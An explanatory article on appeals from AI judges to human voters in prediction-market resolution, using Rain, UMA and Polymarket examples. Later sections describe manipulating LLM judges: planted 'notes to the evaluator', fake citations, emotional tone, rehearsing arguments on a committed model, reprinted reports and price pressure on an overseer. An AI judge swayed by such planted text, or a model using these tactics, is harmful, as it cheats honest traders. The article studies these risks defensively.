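# Appeals from AI judges to human voters in automated resolution systems

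## How a dispute moves from an AI ruling to a human vote

An automated resolution system decides the official outcome of a question so that a program can pay out money on it. Most serve prediction markets, where people buy and sell claims on future events such as elections, court rulings or football results. In a few, an AI now rules first when traders disagree about what happened, and people can overturn its ruling on appeal. One is Rain, a protocol (a shared set of programs) on the Arbitrum blockchain that lets anyone open a market. According to *Rain launches its decentralized prediction markets protocol* (Shakyawar, 2025), published when the public beta opened in November 2025, an AI "judge" gives an initial ruling, and "human oracles" make the final decision if somebody challenges it.

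A share in a prediction market pays a fixed sum if its outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. For example, Gensyn (2025) runs markets on contests between machine-learning models, where a share pays one token if its model wins and zero otherwise. If a share that pays a dollar trades at 60 cents, traders as a group put the chance of that outcome at about 60%.

The share pays according to a written rule about the event. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Fortune (2024) reported the rule on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The market would resolve once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the election for the same candidate. If they didn't, it would pay on whoever was inaugurated, so a trader who picked the right candidate might have to wait until January for the money.

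### Why the contract needs an oracle

The money in such a market sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them when set conditions are met. The program can read only data on its own chain, so it can check a balance or a date but not whether a bridge opened last Tuesday. An oracle is any person, group or program that supplies a smart contract with this kind of information about the outside world. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, the contract then acts on the answer automatically and irreversibly, so all the checking has to happen before the payment.

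An oracle can settle some questions with a data feed, such as the price of bitcoin at noon. For outcomes that require judgment, the developer documentation of Sui, another blockchain, recommends a different process. Somebody posts an answer along with a bond, which is money they lose if the answer is rejected. Others then have a limited time to object, and if anyone does, an authority that the designer chose in advance decides.

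Even questions that seem factual can require judgment. More than $6 million traded on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, according to a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The market could follow official information or the consensus of credible reporting, which pointed to different winners. The disagreement was about which source counted, so more news would not have settled it.

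### Accepting an answer unless someone objects

Rain and Polymarket both use an optimistic system, which accepts an answer as true unless someone challenges it in time. The main reason is that, if most answers are right, a full hearing for every market would waste days and fees on questions nobody doubts.

Somebody makes a first report, which opens a challenge window. If nobody objects before the window closes, the report becomes final and, in Sui's template, the reporter gets the bond back. If someone objects, the case goes to whoever hears disputes, and the loser's bond pays the winner. Avoiding a dispute can save days. Polymarket gives about two hours for an undisputed result and four to six days for a disputed one.

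The lack of a dispute is evidence that a report is right only if people with something to lose are watching. When nobody checks, a wrong report passes as easily as a right one. UMA, the oracle that Polymarket uses, has a system to help users check reports for this reason. According to PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process*, a Discord channel logs every report, and each report gets its own discussion thread where users check the answer and organise a dispute if it looks wrong.

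### One market, from the last trade to the payout

In an invented example, Rain hosts a market on the question "Will the Calder Street bridge reopen to traffic by 31 March?" Ana buys 400 Yes shares at 60 cents each, and Ben buys 400 No shares at 40 cents each. Together they pay $400, which the winner will collect, leaving fees aside. Rain's developer kit for V2, the second version of the protocol, makes explicit that one Yes share and one No share are together worth $1. It lets a user split five dollars of a dollar-pegged token into five Yes and five No shares, and merge the pairs back into money. Other people also trade, bringing the total volume to $20,000. On 30 March the bridge opens to buses only, and cars have to wait until 6 April.

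Trading stops at the end time the market's creator set. In V2, anyone may then close the market by posting a bond, according to Hacken's *Smart Contract Code Review and Security Analysis Report for RAIN* (June 2026). The contract is in the NotDisputed state.

The first report comes next. The creator chose who would make it when setting up the market. *Public markets*, a help page from Rain Trade, a trading site on the protocol, lists two options. With manual resolution, the creator or any other user reports the result and earns 0.2% to 0.3% of the volume if the report is correct. With the second option, an AI oracle reports the result for 30 cents per outcome. The launch press release, HackerNoon's *Rain Launches Alpha Version Of Their Fully Decentralized, And Automated Options Protocol* (2025), identifies this oracle as Delphi, made by the company Olympus AI. (Gensyn's market, also called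 Delphi, is a separate product.) Several "explorer" agents gather evidence independently, a majority of them must agree, and a final "extractor" turns the findings into an answer that the contract can use. Suppose the explorers find many headlines that read "Calder Street bridge reopens", and Delphi reports Yes.

Ben now has an hour to open a dispute. According to Rain's *Smart Contract Architecture*, an undated description of the code, any participant can do so in that time by depositing collateral, Rain's word for the bond, which is $20 in this market. Ben pays, and the state changes to Disputed. Each option in a market has a resolver, the only address with the right to name the winner, and Ben's dispute transfers that right to the AI judge.

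Ben can also argue his case. Rain's developer kit accepts text, images, video, PDF files and YouTube links as evidence from the disputer, the market's creator and the person who proposed the result. Ben uploads a city notice that bars private cars until 6 April. The AI judge, which the kit calls Lex, reviews the claims and evidence and names a winner. Suppose it sides with Ben because it decides that a bridge closed to cars has not reopened to traffic. In V2, the judge can also rule "too early", which undoes the closing and sends the market back to wait. Ben would then get his $20 back, and whoever had closed the market prematurely would lose their bond to the resolver.

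The ruling opens a second window for objections, and this time Ana objects. She calls the same contract function that Ben did. Because a dispute already exists, her call counts as an appeal, and the state becomes Appealed. The contract then requests a separate voting contract from an outside "oracle factory", with a number of voters that depends on the size of the market. The human oracles have a set period to vote, which is three days in the developer kit's example. They read the market's rule for themselves and decide, say, that buses are traffic. Their decision is final, and the outcome is Yes.

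Ana claims her $400 and gets her bond back. Under the terms in Rain Trade's *Filing a dispute*, Ben's $20 goes to whoever filed the first report, because the vote reached the same outcome as that report.

The names in all this can mislead. Rain uses "oracle" both for Delphi at the start and for the human voters at the end, and the launch text calls Delphi's extractor a "judge" although it only helps to write the first report. None of the three states means "settled", either. A case on which Lex has ruled stays Disputed unless someone appeals, and it becomes final when time runs out: before it pays anyone in a public market, the contract checks that the window has passed and deals with any challenge still pending. (V2 adds a fourth state, Refunded.)

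In private markets, which people enter with an access code, the creator reports the outcome. According to Rain Trade's *Private markets*, a dispute then goes straight to human oracles without an AI ruling. In November 2025, Shakyawar described the escalation process as "similar" for private and public markets, so either the design has changed since then or that description left out the difference.

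Rain's documents also give different lengths for the challenge window. The launch text of September 2025 gave 15 minutes. The later architecture documentation gives one hour, as does Blockworks' *Token Transparency Rain* (2026), a disclosure filing dated 19 August. The V2 developer kit, also undated, shows two hours as an example value. The market's contract sets the binding figure, which the kit can read. With a one-hour window, Ana would have received her money an hour after Delphi's report if Ben had not challenged it. With both challenges, she waits a little over three days, plus however long Lex takes.

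### Writing the first report or judging it

An AI can write the first report or decide a dispute over it. UMA has tried the first role. In June 2025 it launched the Optimistic Truth Bot, an experimental agent that answers live Polymarket questions alongside the human reporters (UMA, 2025). At launch, the bot published its answers on the social network X and wrote nothing to the blockchain. A July follow-up explained that a router passes each question to a specialised solver and an overseer audits every answer, with no money at risk (UMA, 2025). Even if such a bot submitted actual reports, people would still decide disputes, because UMA sends disputed reports to a vote of its token holders. Rain can also have an AI write the first report, but unlike UMA it uses an AI, Lex, to decide disputes.

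UMA claimed "upwards of 90% accuracy" for the bot. Even if that figure is correct, it is a poor guide to how the same AI would do as a judge, because a judge would rule only on disputed markets. If 980 of 1,000 markets are easy and 20 end in a dispute, a bot that gets 95% of the easy ones right (931) and half of the disputed ones (10) is right 941 times, or about 94%. Its rulings on the disputed markets would still be no better than chance.

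Mistakes are also harder to correct when the AI is a judge than when it only writes first reports. A single objection is enough to set aside a wrong first report, while a wrong ruling stands until somebody pays for an appeal and enough voters side with them. A designer who makes the AI a judge therefore has to think harder about its instructions and its evidence, much of which will come from people with a financial stake in the answer. The designer also has to think harder about which disputes the AI may close, what an appeal costs, how large a majority reverses a ruling, and which cases to use when counting the AI's errors. Most of these choices are less pressing for an AI that only writes first reports.

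Rain uses AI for both jobs, so Delphi and Lex may well make the same mistake if they rely on the same headlines. The human vote would then be the first independent review of the case.

### Speed, cost, accuracy and resistance to manipulation

A designer wants a process that is fast, cheap, accurate, and hard for an interested party to rig. Improving one of these qualities tends to weaken another.

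A shorter dispute window settles markets faster but leaves less time to contest a report. Suppose Delphi had reported on the bridge shortly after midnight, under the 15-minute window in the launch text. Unless Ben was awake and online during those 15 minutes, the report would have become final even though he had good grounds to contest it. A one-hour window would give him a better chance, but every winner would wait four times as long, even in markets that nobody disputes.

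Delphi is cheap. It charges 60 cents for a market with two outcomes, while a human reporter on the bridge market could earn $40 to $60. But according to Rain Trade, the AI oracle always selects one of the listed options so that the market is sure to resolve. It therefore picks an option even when the evidence is so thin that a person could hold off, and the contract treats that guess the same as a finding based on evidence.

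UMA made reports more accurate by letting fewer people submit them. Many reports used to come in too early and from inexperienced people, who then lost their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict reporting, market by market, to a list of accounts that UMA approves based on their past accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) found that incorrect reports fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a before-and-after comparison of the first months. The exact sizes deserve some caution because UMA is evaluating its own reform and the mix of markets changes from month to month, but drops are what one would expect. However, the list held only 177 addresses by November, and a group of that size is easier to bribe or pressure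 than an open crowd.

Resistance to manipulation can in turn reduce accuracy. Kleros, a system of paid online jurors, has no official judge whom a litigant could corrupt. It therefore also has nobody to certify which jurors were right, so it pays those who vote with the majority and takes part of the stake of those who don't. A juror earns money by predicting the other jurors' votes and gets nothing extra for an independently justified decision (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The evidence is usually, but not always, the best clue to how the others will vote.

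Results can also come under pressure in systems without a judge. UMA uses a token-weighted vote, in which each person's weight is the number of tokens they have staked. A $16 million Polymarket market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025 resolved to Yes, although the government had released no documents. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* relays the accusation that large holders pushed the result through. An accusation in the trade press isn't proof, but manipulation is an obvious concern when voters can buy more weight.

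Most of these systems advertise that they have no central authority, which means only that no single party can impose an outcome. *Augur* (2015), the paper behind one of the earliest blockchain prediction markets, contrasts its design with markets in which one trusted judge determines the result. In Augur, a designated reporter reports the outcome first, and the community can dispute that report. Chainlink's *Prediction Market Resolutions Explained* likewise says that no single party should be able to alter an outcome for its own financial gain. Many parties can still have some power, and operators sometimes add more. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited UMA's set-up for the newest Polymarket contracts, describes it as the old propose-and-dispute model with an added layer of administrative control.

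Rain's public markets meet this standard on paper, since anyone can challenge Delphi or Lex. But the contract represents the AI judge only as an address with the right to name a winner. The code cannot check whether the ruling came from a model or from a person who holds the key, and the protocol's owner can assign the role to a different address. If a ruling goes wrong for any of these reasons, Ana's only remedy is to appeal.

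## Setting up the AI judge: model, instructions and evidence

An appeal costs time and money, so a designer wants an AI judge whose rulings rarely need one. Such a judge is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that reads text and writes an answer. Its written instructions are the prompt. Anyone who can still change the model, the prompt or the permitted evidence once trading has started can change who gets paid, so the designer should fix all of them before the market opens. For the Calder Street bridge, the setup might look like this:

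| What to fix | Possible setting for the bridge market |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, run five times, with the majority answer counting |
| Prompt | The market's rule, plus a definition: "traffic" includes private cars, so buses alone do not count |
| Sources | The city's road notices or, if there are none, two named local newspapers |
| Evidence from the parties | Documents and links, which a program compares with the original publisher's copy |
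| Reasons | The words of the rule and the source that decided the case |
| Other answers | "Too early" if the bridge is closed and the deadline has not passed; "undecided" if the city's notices conflict |

Ana and Ben's dispute went to human voters because their rule did not define "traffic". With the definition above, Ana would have had little reason to appeal.

### Committing to the model and prompt in advance

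Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes a way to make such a setup binding in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The market's creator records the exact model version and prompt on the blockchain when the market opens. Traders can read both, see which sources the model may use, and choose not to trade if they object. After the event, the recorded model runs with the recorded prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

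This commitment stops anyone from quietly changing the rules midway. Suppose the operator of the bridge market holds "No" shares. It could try to add the definition of "traffic" on 30 March, when the buses start running, but the commitment would let everybody see that the prompt had changed. The model also owns no shares or tokens, so nobody can bribe it. Gensyn similarly argues that fixing the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) makes its answer nearly independent of who has bet on what. UMA's human reporters, by contrast, can see the bets before they answer.

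Recording a model on the blockchain doesn't prove that the operator ran it. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* concedes that traders have to trust the operator when AI judges run in a closed system. Outsiders can check a ruling only if they can run the same model on the same evidence, so the operator has to publish the evidence as well.

Even then, the judge's answers may differ between runs. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) ran five models three times each on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each gave the same answer all three times in about 96% of the markets, but GPT-4o did so in only 64%. The models could search the web, so some of the variation may come from finding different pages. An operator could run the judge privately until it gave a convenient answer and publish only that one, so the commitment should also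 cover the number of runs and how to combine their answers.

Companies that host models withdraw old versions, so the recorded model may also be gone by the time of the event, and then nobody can run the judge. The designer can name a successor in advance, but traders would be accepting a model they may not be able to examine. Sending the case straight to the human oracles is safer but slower. The designer could also choose an open-weight model from the start, which anyone can download and keep.

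However, anyone who can keep a copy of the model can also test arguments on it before submitting them. Ben could write twenty versions of his argument, run each through the recorded model and prompt, and submit the one that wins most often. He could do the same with a hosted model if he can buy access, but he would have to pay for each attempt and the host might notice.

Hall sees predictability as an advantage, even in an imperfect judge, because traders can account for a model's known habits when they decide what to pay. This seems right for a habit such as counting buses as traffic, which affects all Yes holders in the same way, but wrong for one such as favouring whichever side sounds more confident, which benefits the people who have discovered it. Gensyn names this bias and warns that errors people can learn in advance make a judge easy to attack.

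A designer could make practice harder by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt and revealing the text after the ruling. The fingerprint would prove that the prompt hadn't changed, but traders would be betting under instructions they couldn't read. It would be better for traders if the designer published the prompt and a list of several models, then drew one model at random after the evidence closes. Ben would then have to find an argument that works on all of them.

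A locked prompt also rules out later clarifications. Polymarket occasionally adds "additional context" to a market after trading begins, although it isn't allowed to change the basic intent of the question. These additions are useful when something happens that the market's creator didn't foresee, but they also move prices while people hold shares, which a commitment is supposed to prevent.

Hall acknowledges further weaknesses. The model may misread an article or make up a fact. Traders may plant stories in the outlets that the prompt names, which is expensive with a major newspaper but perhaps feasible with a small one. A rich attacker could try to slip material into the model's training data, but would have to do so long before the market opens, and it might not work. If every creator picks a different model and prompt, traders can't easily compare markets, and their money spreads thinly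 across them.

To deal with this last problem, a16z crypto recommends testing AI judges on low-stakes markets and then agreeing on default combinations of model and prompt. Shared defaults would be easier to audit, but people would also gain more from practicing against them, since an argument that works in one market might work in hundreds. Hall's article reports no trial of a committed judge, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

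### When the named sources disagree

Committing to a rule in advance does not correct its flaws. The rule for the market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election looked clear. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* reproduces the text, which said the market would pay Yes if Nicolás Maduro won. The primary source was official information from Venezuela, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice".

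The electoral commission announced that Maduro had won with 51.2% of the vote, and his odds on Polymarket rose to 95%, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. The opposition also claimed victory, and a dispute at UMA followed. UMA resolved the market for the opposition leader, according to cryptonewz (2024), which relays an article in The Atlantic.

Traders on both sides could quote the rule, because "primary" suggests that the official result decides the matter whenever there is one, while "will also suffice" suggests that credible reporting is enough by itself. The rule doesn't specify which source prevails if they conflict, so any judge, human or AI, has to choose. A committed LLM might choose the same way every time, but then traders would be betting on how a model interprets the word "primary".

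The creator could have ranked the sources in advance. Ranking the electoral commission first would have meant paying out on a count that observers called fraudulent. To rank the press first, the creator would have had to list the outlets and say how many had to agree, as Polymarket did in its rule for the 2024 US election.

Naming a single source avoids conflicts between sources but can still produce a strange result. a16z crypto describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end, whose rule relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. An AI judge that followed the rule correctly would also have ruled against them.

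It isn't clear how many disputes better drafting would prevent. Gensyn thinks that more precise contracts are the best cure for ambiguity. But when Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed, the best model correctly identified whether a market had been disputed only 57% of the time. They conclude that disputes arise mostly from outside events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmations. Wording may still matter. The Venezuelan rule seems harmless until its two sources disagree, which a model given only the rule can't predict. But a creator can specify in advance which source takes precedence in each pair.

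### Waiting, abstaining and giving reasons

UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot, an AI that can withhold an answer, writes first reports, but a judge could be built from the same parts. According to UMA, the bot's router is a small classifier that labels each question as price, sports or general. Price and sports questions go to a solver that writes a short program to query a data source, such as the exchange Binance. General questions go to a solver that uses Perplexity, an AI search engine. If the router has low confidence in its label, it sends the question to both solvers.

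This division of labour makes sense because the questions need different kinds of work. A program can look up the price of bitcoin with almost no chance of error. UMA contrasts this with a market on how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally, where the solver has to find the right recording, obtain a transcript (which may be poor) and count the uses of the phrase. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that an earlier prototype, a single script that scraped the web, failed mainly because it couldn't fetch reliable information.

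The overseer then checks whether the solver's answer matches known patterns of made-up facts, makes claims that go beyond the evidence, or comes too soon. If it finds a problem, it returns the answer with a reason and a suggested fix, which the router adds to the next prompt. If the evidence is too thin, it rejects the answer and the system tries again later.

Being able to wait is valuable because, according to UMA, more than 80% of its disputes are about reports that came too early. An AI that has to choose between Yes and No, such as Rain's Delphi, can't give the right answer in these cases, while Lex can rule "too early".

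An AI judge can't wait as freely as UMA's bot, because the parties have already posted bonds and the winners want their money. So it also needs an "undecided" answer, which would pass the case to the human oracles without making anyone pay for an appeal. This would give their voters more work, and a party who expected to lose might submit confusing evidence to get that answer.

Requiring the judge to give reasons helps the losing side decide whether to appeal. If Lex writes that it relied on the notice barring private cars, Ana knows within minutes that she should argue about the meaning of "traffic". UMA's bot links every answer to a page with its prompt and logs. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a prototype that collects the full text of the web pages a search service cites, rather than the service's excerpts, so a reader can check the answer against the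 same material. Future parties can also learn from published reasons what the judge finds convincing, but a secret ruling would be worse for Ana, who has about an hour to act.

### Keeping market prices away from the judge

UMA's overseer also compares each answer with the live market price, which is a sensible way to catch blunders. If Yes trades at 97 cents and the solver answers No, the solver has probably misread something. But traders set the price, so the check gives them a way to influence the answer.

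Suppose Rain's judge had such an overseer. Just before trading stops, Ana buys 1,000 more Yes shares at an average of 80 cents, which pushes the price to 95 cents. The solver then reads the city's notice and answers No. The overseer sends the answer back because the market price implies only a 5% chance of No. If the second attempt produces a Yes, the answer matches the price and passes. Ana's extra shares cost her $800 and now pay $1,000, so the manipulation has earned her $200. If the second attempt also produces a No, she loses the $800, but the check has still given her side a second chance that Ben's side didn't get.

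Telling the model not to give the market price much weight may not be enough. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Kapetanovic and colleagues found that LLM judges move towards earlier scores they are shown, even when told to disregard them. The same paper notes that judges often ignore a wrong reference answer, so the effect isn't universal. Still, a market price is similar enough to an earlier score that leaving it out is safer.

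Keeping the market price out of the AI judge's evidence takes some effort, because news articles quote Polymarket odds and a web search may find the market itself. The designer also can't then use the price to catch blunders. One compromise is to have a human review any answer that is unexpected given the price, without letting the price change the answer. A trader who moved the price could then delay the ruling but not reverse it.

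People use prices as evidence too. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* says UMA's voters may resolve a market early when it trades near 99.8% and the outcome seems certain. This reasoning can become circular when the traders are AIs. Gensyn describes its market as a closed loop in which AI judges resolve outcomes that AI traders have priced. If the judges and traders have read the same mistaken article, the price adds no independent evidence.

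### Text written to sway the judge

An LLM receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can confuse the two. A party can exploit this by planting a sentence addressed to the judge in a document or web page that the judge will read.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured how often this works. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question. Subramanian then added a "note to the evaluator" to the worse answer and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Every judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading.

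The note reversed 2.3% of Claude Haiku 5.5's correct verdicts, 2.3% of GPT-5.6's without extended reasoning and 1.1% with it, and 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, it reversed 77%. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing text and cost much less to run. The note reversed less than 5% of the correct verdicts for five of them and between 17% and 49% for the other nine.

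So a designer who picks a cheap judge without testing it takes a large risk. With a strong judge, a crude note may even backfire. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75% to 88% with the note present, apparently because it counted the note against the answer containing it. The low rates are somewhat reassuring at best, because they are averages over many cases for notes that Subramanian wrote. Ben has only one case to win and can practise on a committed model until he finds wording that works.

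Evidence that merely looks authoritative is harder to guard against. In another of Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of every generative judge's verdicts, including Opus's. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that misleading legal citations can lead models to wrong answers on questions they would otherwise get right, and that larger models more readily rationalise a false authority. Using a stronger model is therefore not a complete defence. A program can fetch each cited document from its publisher and discard those it can't find, but this takes time and would exclude genuine evidence that has no public copy, such as Ben's own photograph of the bridge.

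Tone can also change an AI judge's verdict. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad, the generative judges in Subramanian's tests kept only 9% to 42% of their verdicts. An honest trader who writes angrily could lose for that reason alone. A separate model could first reduce each submission to a plain list of claims, which would also remove many planted instructions. But it might drop a detail the case depends on, such as the date on a notice.

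### One report in many copies

The headlines Delphi relied on in the bridge market may all have come from one press release. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy in another outlet.

They then tested whether LLM judges treat copies of a report as independent confirmation, using false claims about invented people. Phi4, a mid-sized open model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For the smaller Llama 3.2, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

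A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one story brought Gemini 2.5 Pro down to zero but made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama. These models are older than the ones Subramanian tested, so current judges may do better. Adding an "unsure" option didn't solve the problem either. Phi4 chose "unsure" for 68% of the claims after one report but for only about 4% after three copies, so a few reprints can make a judge stop abstaining.

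A more effective defence is to detect the copies and show the judge one report from each group. In a test by Metales and colleagues, who inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, this cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9%. Phi4 still accepted 34% when an AI had reworded the copies and padded them with invented details. The method also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama. It doesn't catch outlets that agree to publish the same falsehood without copying each other.

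### Tampering with the source

Sometimes authentic evidence records something that has been faked. In April 2026, Polymarket's contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris relied on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April, its reading jumped by about 4°C. On 15 April, it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Each spike set that day's high. Traders had bet about $1.4 million on the two days together, and one trader made more than $21,000 on the second day.

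Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint about tampering. Members of a weather forum speculated that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) came out.

A judge whose instructions named only this station would have read 22°C and ruled accordingly, however good its model. Comparison with other data exposed the spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who had set up alerts for extreme swings, described it as "an isolated jump, at one single station" in The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*.

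A rule could use the median temperature reading from three stations. If the readings were 22, 18 and 18, the result would be 18, and a cheat would have to tamper with two stations to change it. However, this would require maintaining more data feeds, and the market would no longer be about the temperature at the airport. Polymarket instead switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April, which removed the suspect sensor but left the contracts dependent on one location.

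### Evidence that a party leaves out

A party can also mislead the judge without forging anything. Ben might upload the paragraph of the city's notice that bars cars and omit the one that says buses are running again. The usual remedy is to let the other side reply, but in the bridge market Rain would accept a reply only from the creator or from Delphi, which proposed the result. Unless the creator replies, Lex may receive evidence only from Ben, although Ana has $400 at stake. Letting every shareholder submit evidence would fix this, but it would also give Lex more text to read and create more places to hide instructions.

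*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) analyses selective submission in a market where the evidence determines the outcome. Once a set number of pieces, K, has arrived, the market calculates what share of them supports each outcome. It then draws the winner at random, giving better odds to outcomes with more support. A trader who withholds m pieces can change an outcome's share by at most m/K, so hiding 5 pieces out of 100 changes it by at most five percentage points. The authors use a limit on this influence to show that traders gain very little by hiding evidence.

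The result assumes that traders can withhold evidence but not forge it, so somebody still has to verify each piece. The paper suggests using an LLM for this, with decisions that people can dispute by staking money. The random draw can also pick the answer with less support. If 60% of the evidence supports Yes and 40% supports No, No still wins about 12% of the time at a moderately decisive setting (a "temperature" of 0.1 in the paper's formula). This may be tolerable for a question like which AI model is better at a task, where every test adds a little information. It doesn't suit the bridge market, where one notice from the city can outweigh fifty headlines.

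For a market like that, the judge should also look for evidence itself, starting with the full version of anything a party has quoted. It may miss what both parties left out if it searches only the sources named in advance, but searching the whole web will also bring up the copied reports and planted pages.

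## Deciding which cases the AI may close

Even a carefully prepared AI judge will get some cases wrong, so the designer has to decide which rulings can stand without human review. A case can go to people because a party objects, as in Rain and UMA, or because the system detects that its answer may be wrong, and these two triggers miss different mistakes.

### Waiting for a party to object

Rain's human oracles see a case in a public market only if somebody appeals. They have no work to do when everybody accepts the outcome, and traders can appeal based on what they know. For example, Ben may have driven to the Calder Street bridge on 31 March and found a barrier across the road, which is information no model could get from the headlines.

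The weakness is that a wrong ruling becomes final if nobody contests it. Suppose Lex wrongly ruled for Yes, and forty people held ten No shares each instead of Ben holding all 400. Anyone who contested the ruling would have to risk a $20 bond to recover $10, and each could hope that somebody else would do it.

In a post on recent improvements to its oracle, UMA reports that 98% of answers pass without a dispute. Most disputes concern timing, so people contest only about 0.4% of answers on accuracy. Nobody contests the other 99.6% on accuracy, though some of those answers may be wrong. UMA concludes that its voters converge on the same answer in 99.6% of the cases that reach a vote, but that doesn't follow, because the figure is a share of all answers, including those that never reach a vote.

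### Letting the system detect its own doubt

According to UMA, the overseer in its Optimistic Truth Bot marks an answer as unsafe if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome, and after four failed attempts it labels the market "too early". An AI judge could instead send such a case to human voters, but traders can move the price, so a designer would want other signals as well.

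One such signal is disagreement between models. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested it on 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for contracts on events. The markets all closed in or after May 2025, a date Kota chose so that the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes in training. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources, and three models read the same ones. Each model answered Yes or No and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. An answer counted as right if it matched Kalshi's resolution.

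The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and one from OpenAI. The OpenAI model is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the methods chapter but as GPT-4o in the results, so it is unclear which one produced the answers.

Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time. A majority vote reached 82.93%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.43%, the best result in the study. The weighted vote gave only 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls the gain statistically significant, but the reported tests compare the voting methods with each other, not with DeepSeek.

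Agreement was much more useful as a warning than as a way to improve the answers. When all three models agreed, they were right 88.34% of the time, against 57.82% when they split two to one. Always answering No would have scored 59% on the full set. Confidence helped to separate good answers from bad ones, but only when the models agreed:

| Models' answers | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
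|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 551 | 12 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 313 | 102 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 122 | 89 | 57.82% |

Kota proposes closing only the unanimous, high-confidence cases, which make up 47% of the total, and sending the rest to people. A case is high-confidence if the three models' average confidence is above 0.91, the median.

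The 97.87% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Kota set the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so the cut-off may work less well on new ones. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, because some markets are split into several Yes/No questions. For example, a market about which companies will go public becomes a separate question for each company, and one good article can then produce several correct answers.

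### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake that they all make. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time (0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18). All three would be wrong on about 7 of the 1,189 questions in Kota's test, but they were actually all wrong on 114.

Kota measured this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they fall on exactly the same questions. The correlation ranged from 0.529 for the OpenAI model and Llama to 0.689 for DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

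Some of the overlap comes from the shared evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models treated the absence of a report as proof that the rise hadn't happened.

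Kota attributes other errors to shared habits of interpretation. All three models judged that a US budget bill would probably cut Medicaid by more than the $800 billion named in a market, but they answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. A better search might have fixed this case too. Kota also suggests letting the models abstain, which could have helped with the share index, where they had identified their only evidence as forecasts.

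Using different models or searches wouldn't necessarily make the errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasting differs from establishing what has already happened, but the comparison suggests that the judgments of three models are much less independent than those of three people.

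Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that answered wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the one that was right.

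Disagreement between models may become a weaker signal of error as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. They make fewer mistakes, but all the models could agree on a larger share of those mistakes. Chainlink likewise doubts that consensus between models can remove biases that come from shared training data.

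The same limit applies to deliberate manipulation. Kota points out that a planted article that fools two of the three models would split the vote and send the case to people. An article that fools all three would produce a unanimous ruling. In Rain, a split among Delphi's explorers could serve as a warning, but in the bridge market they would probably all have read the same headlines and agreed.

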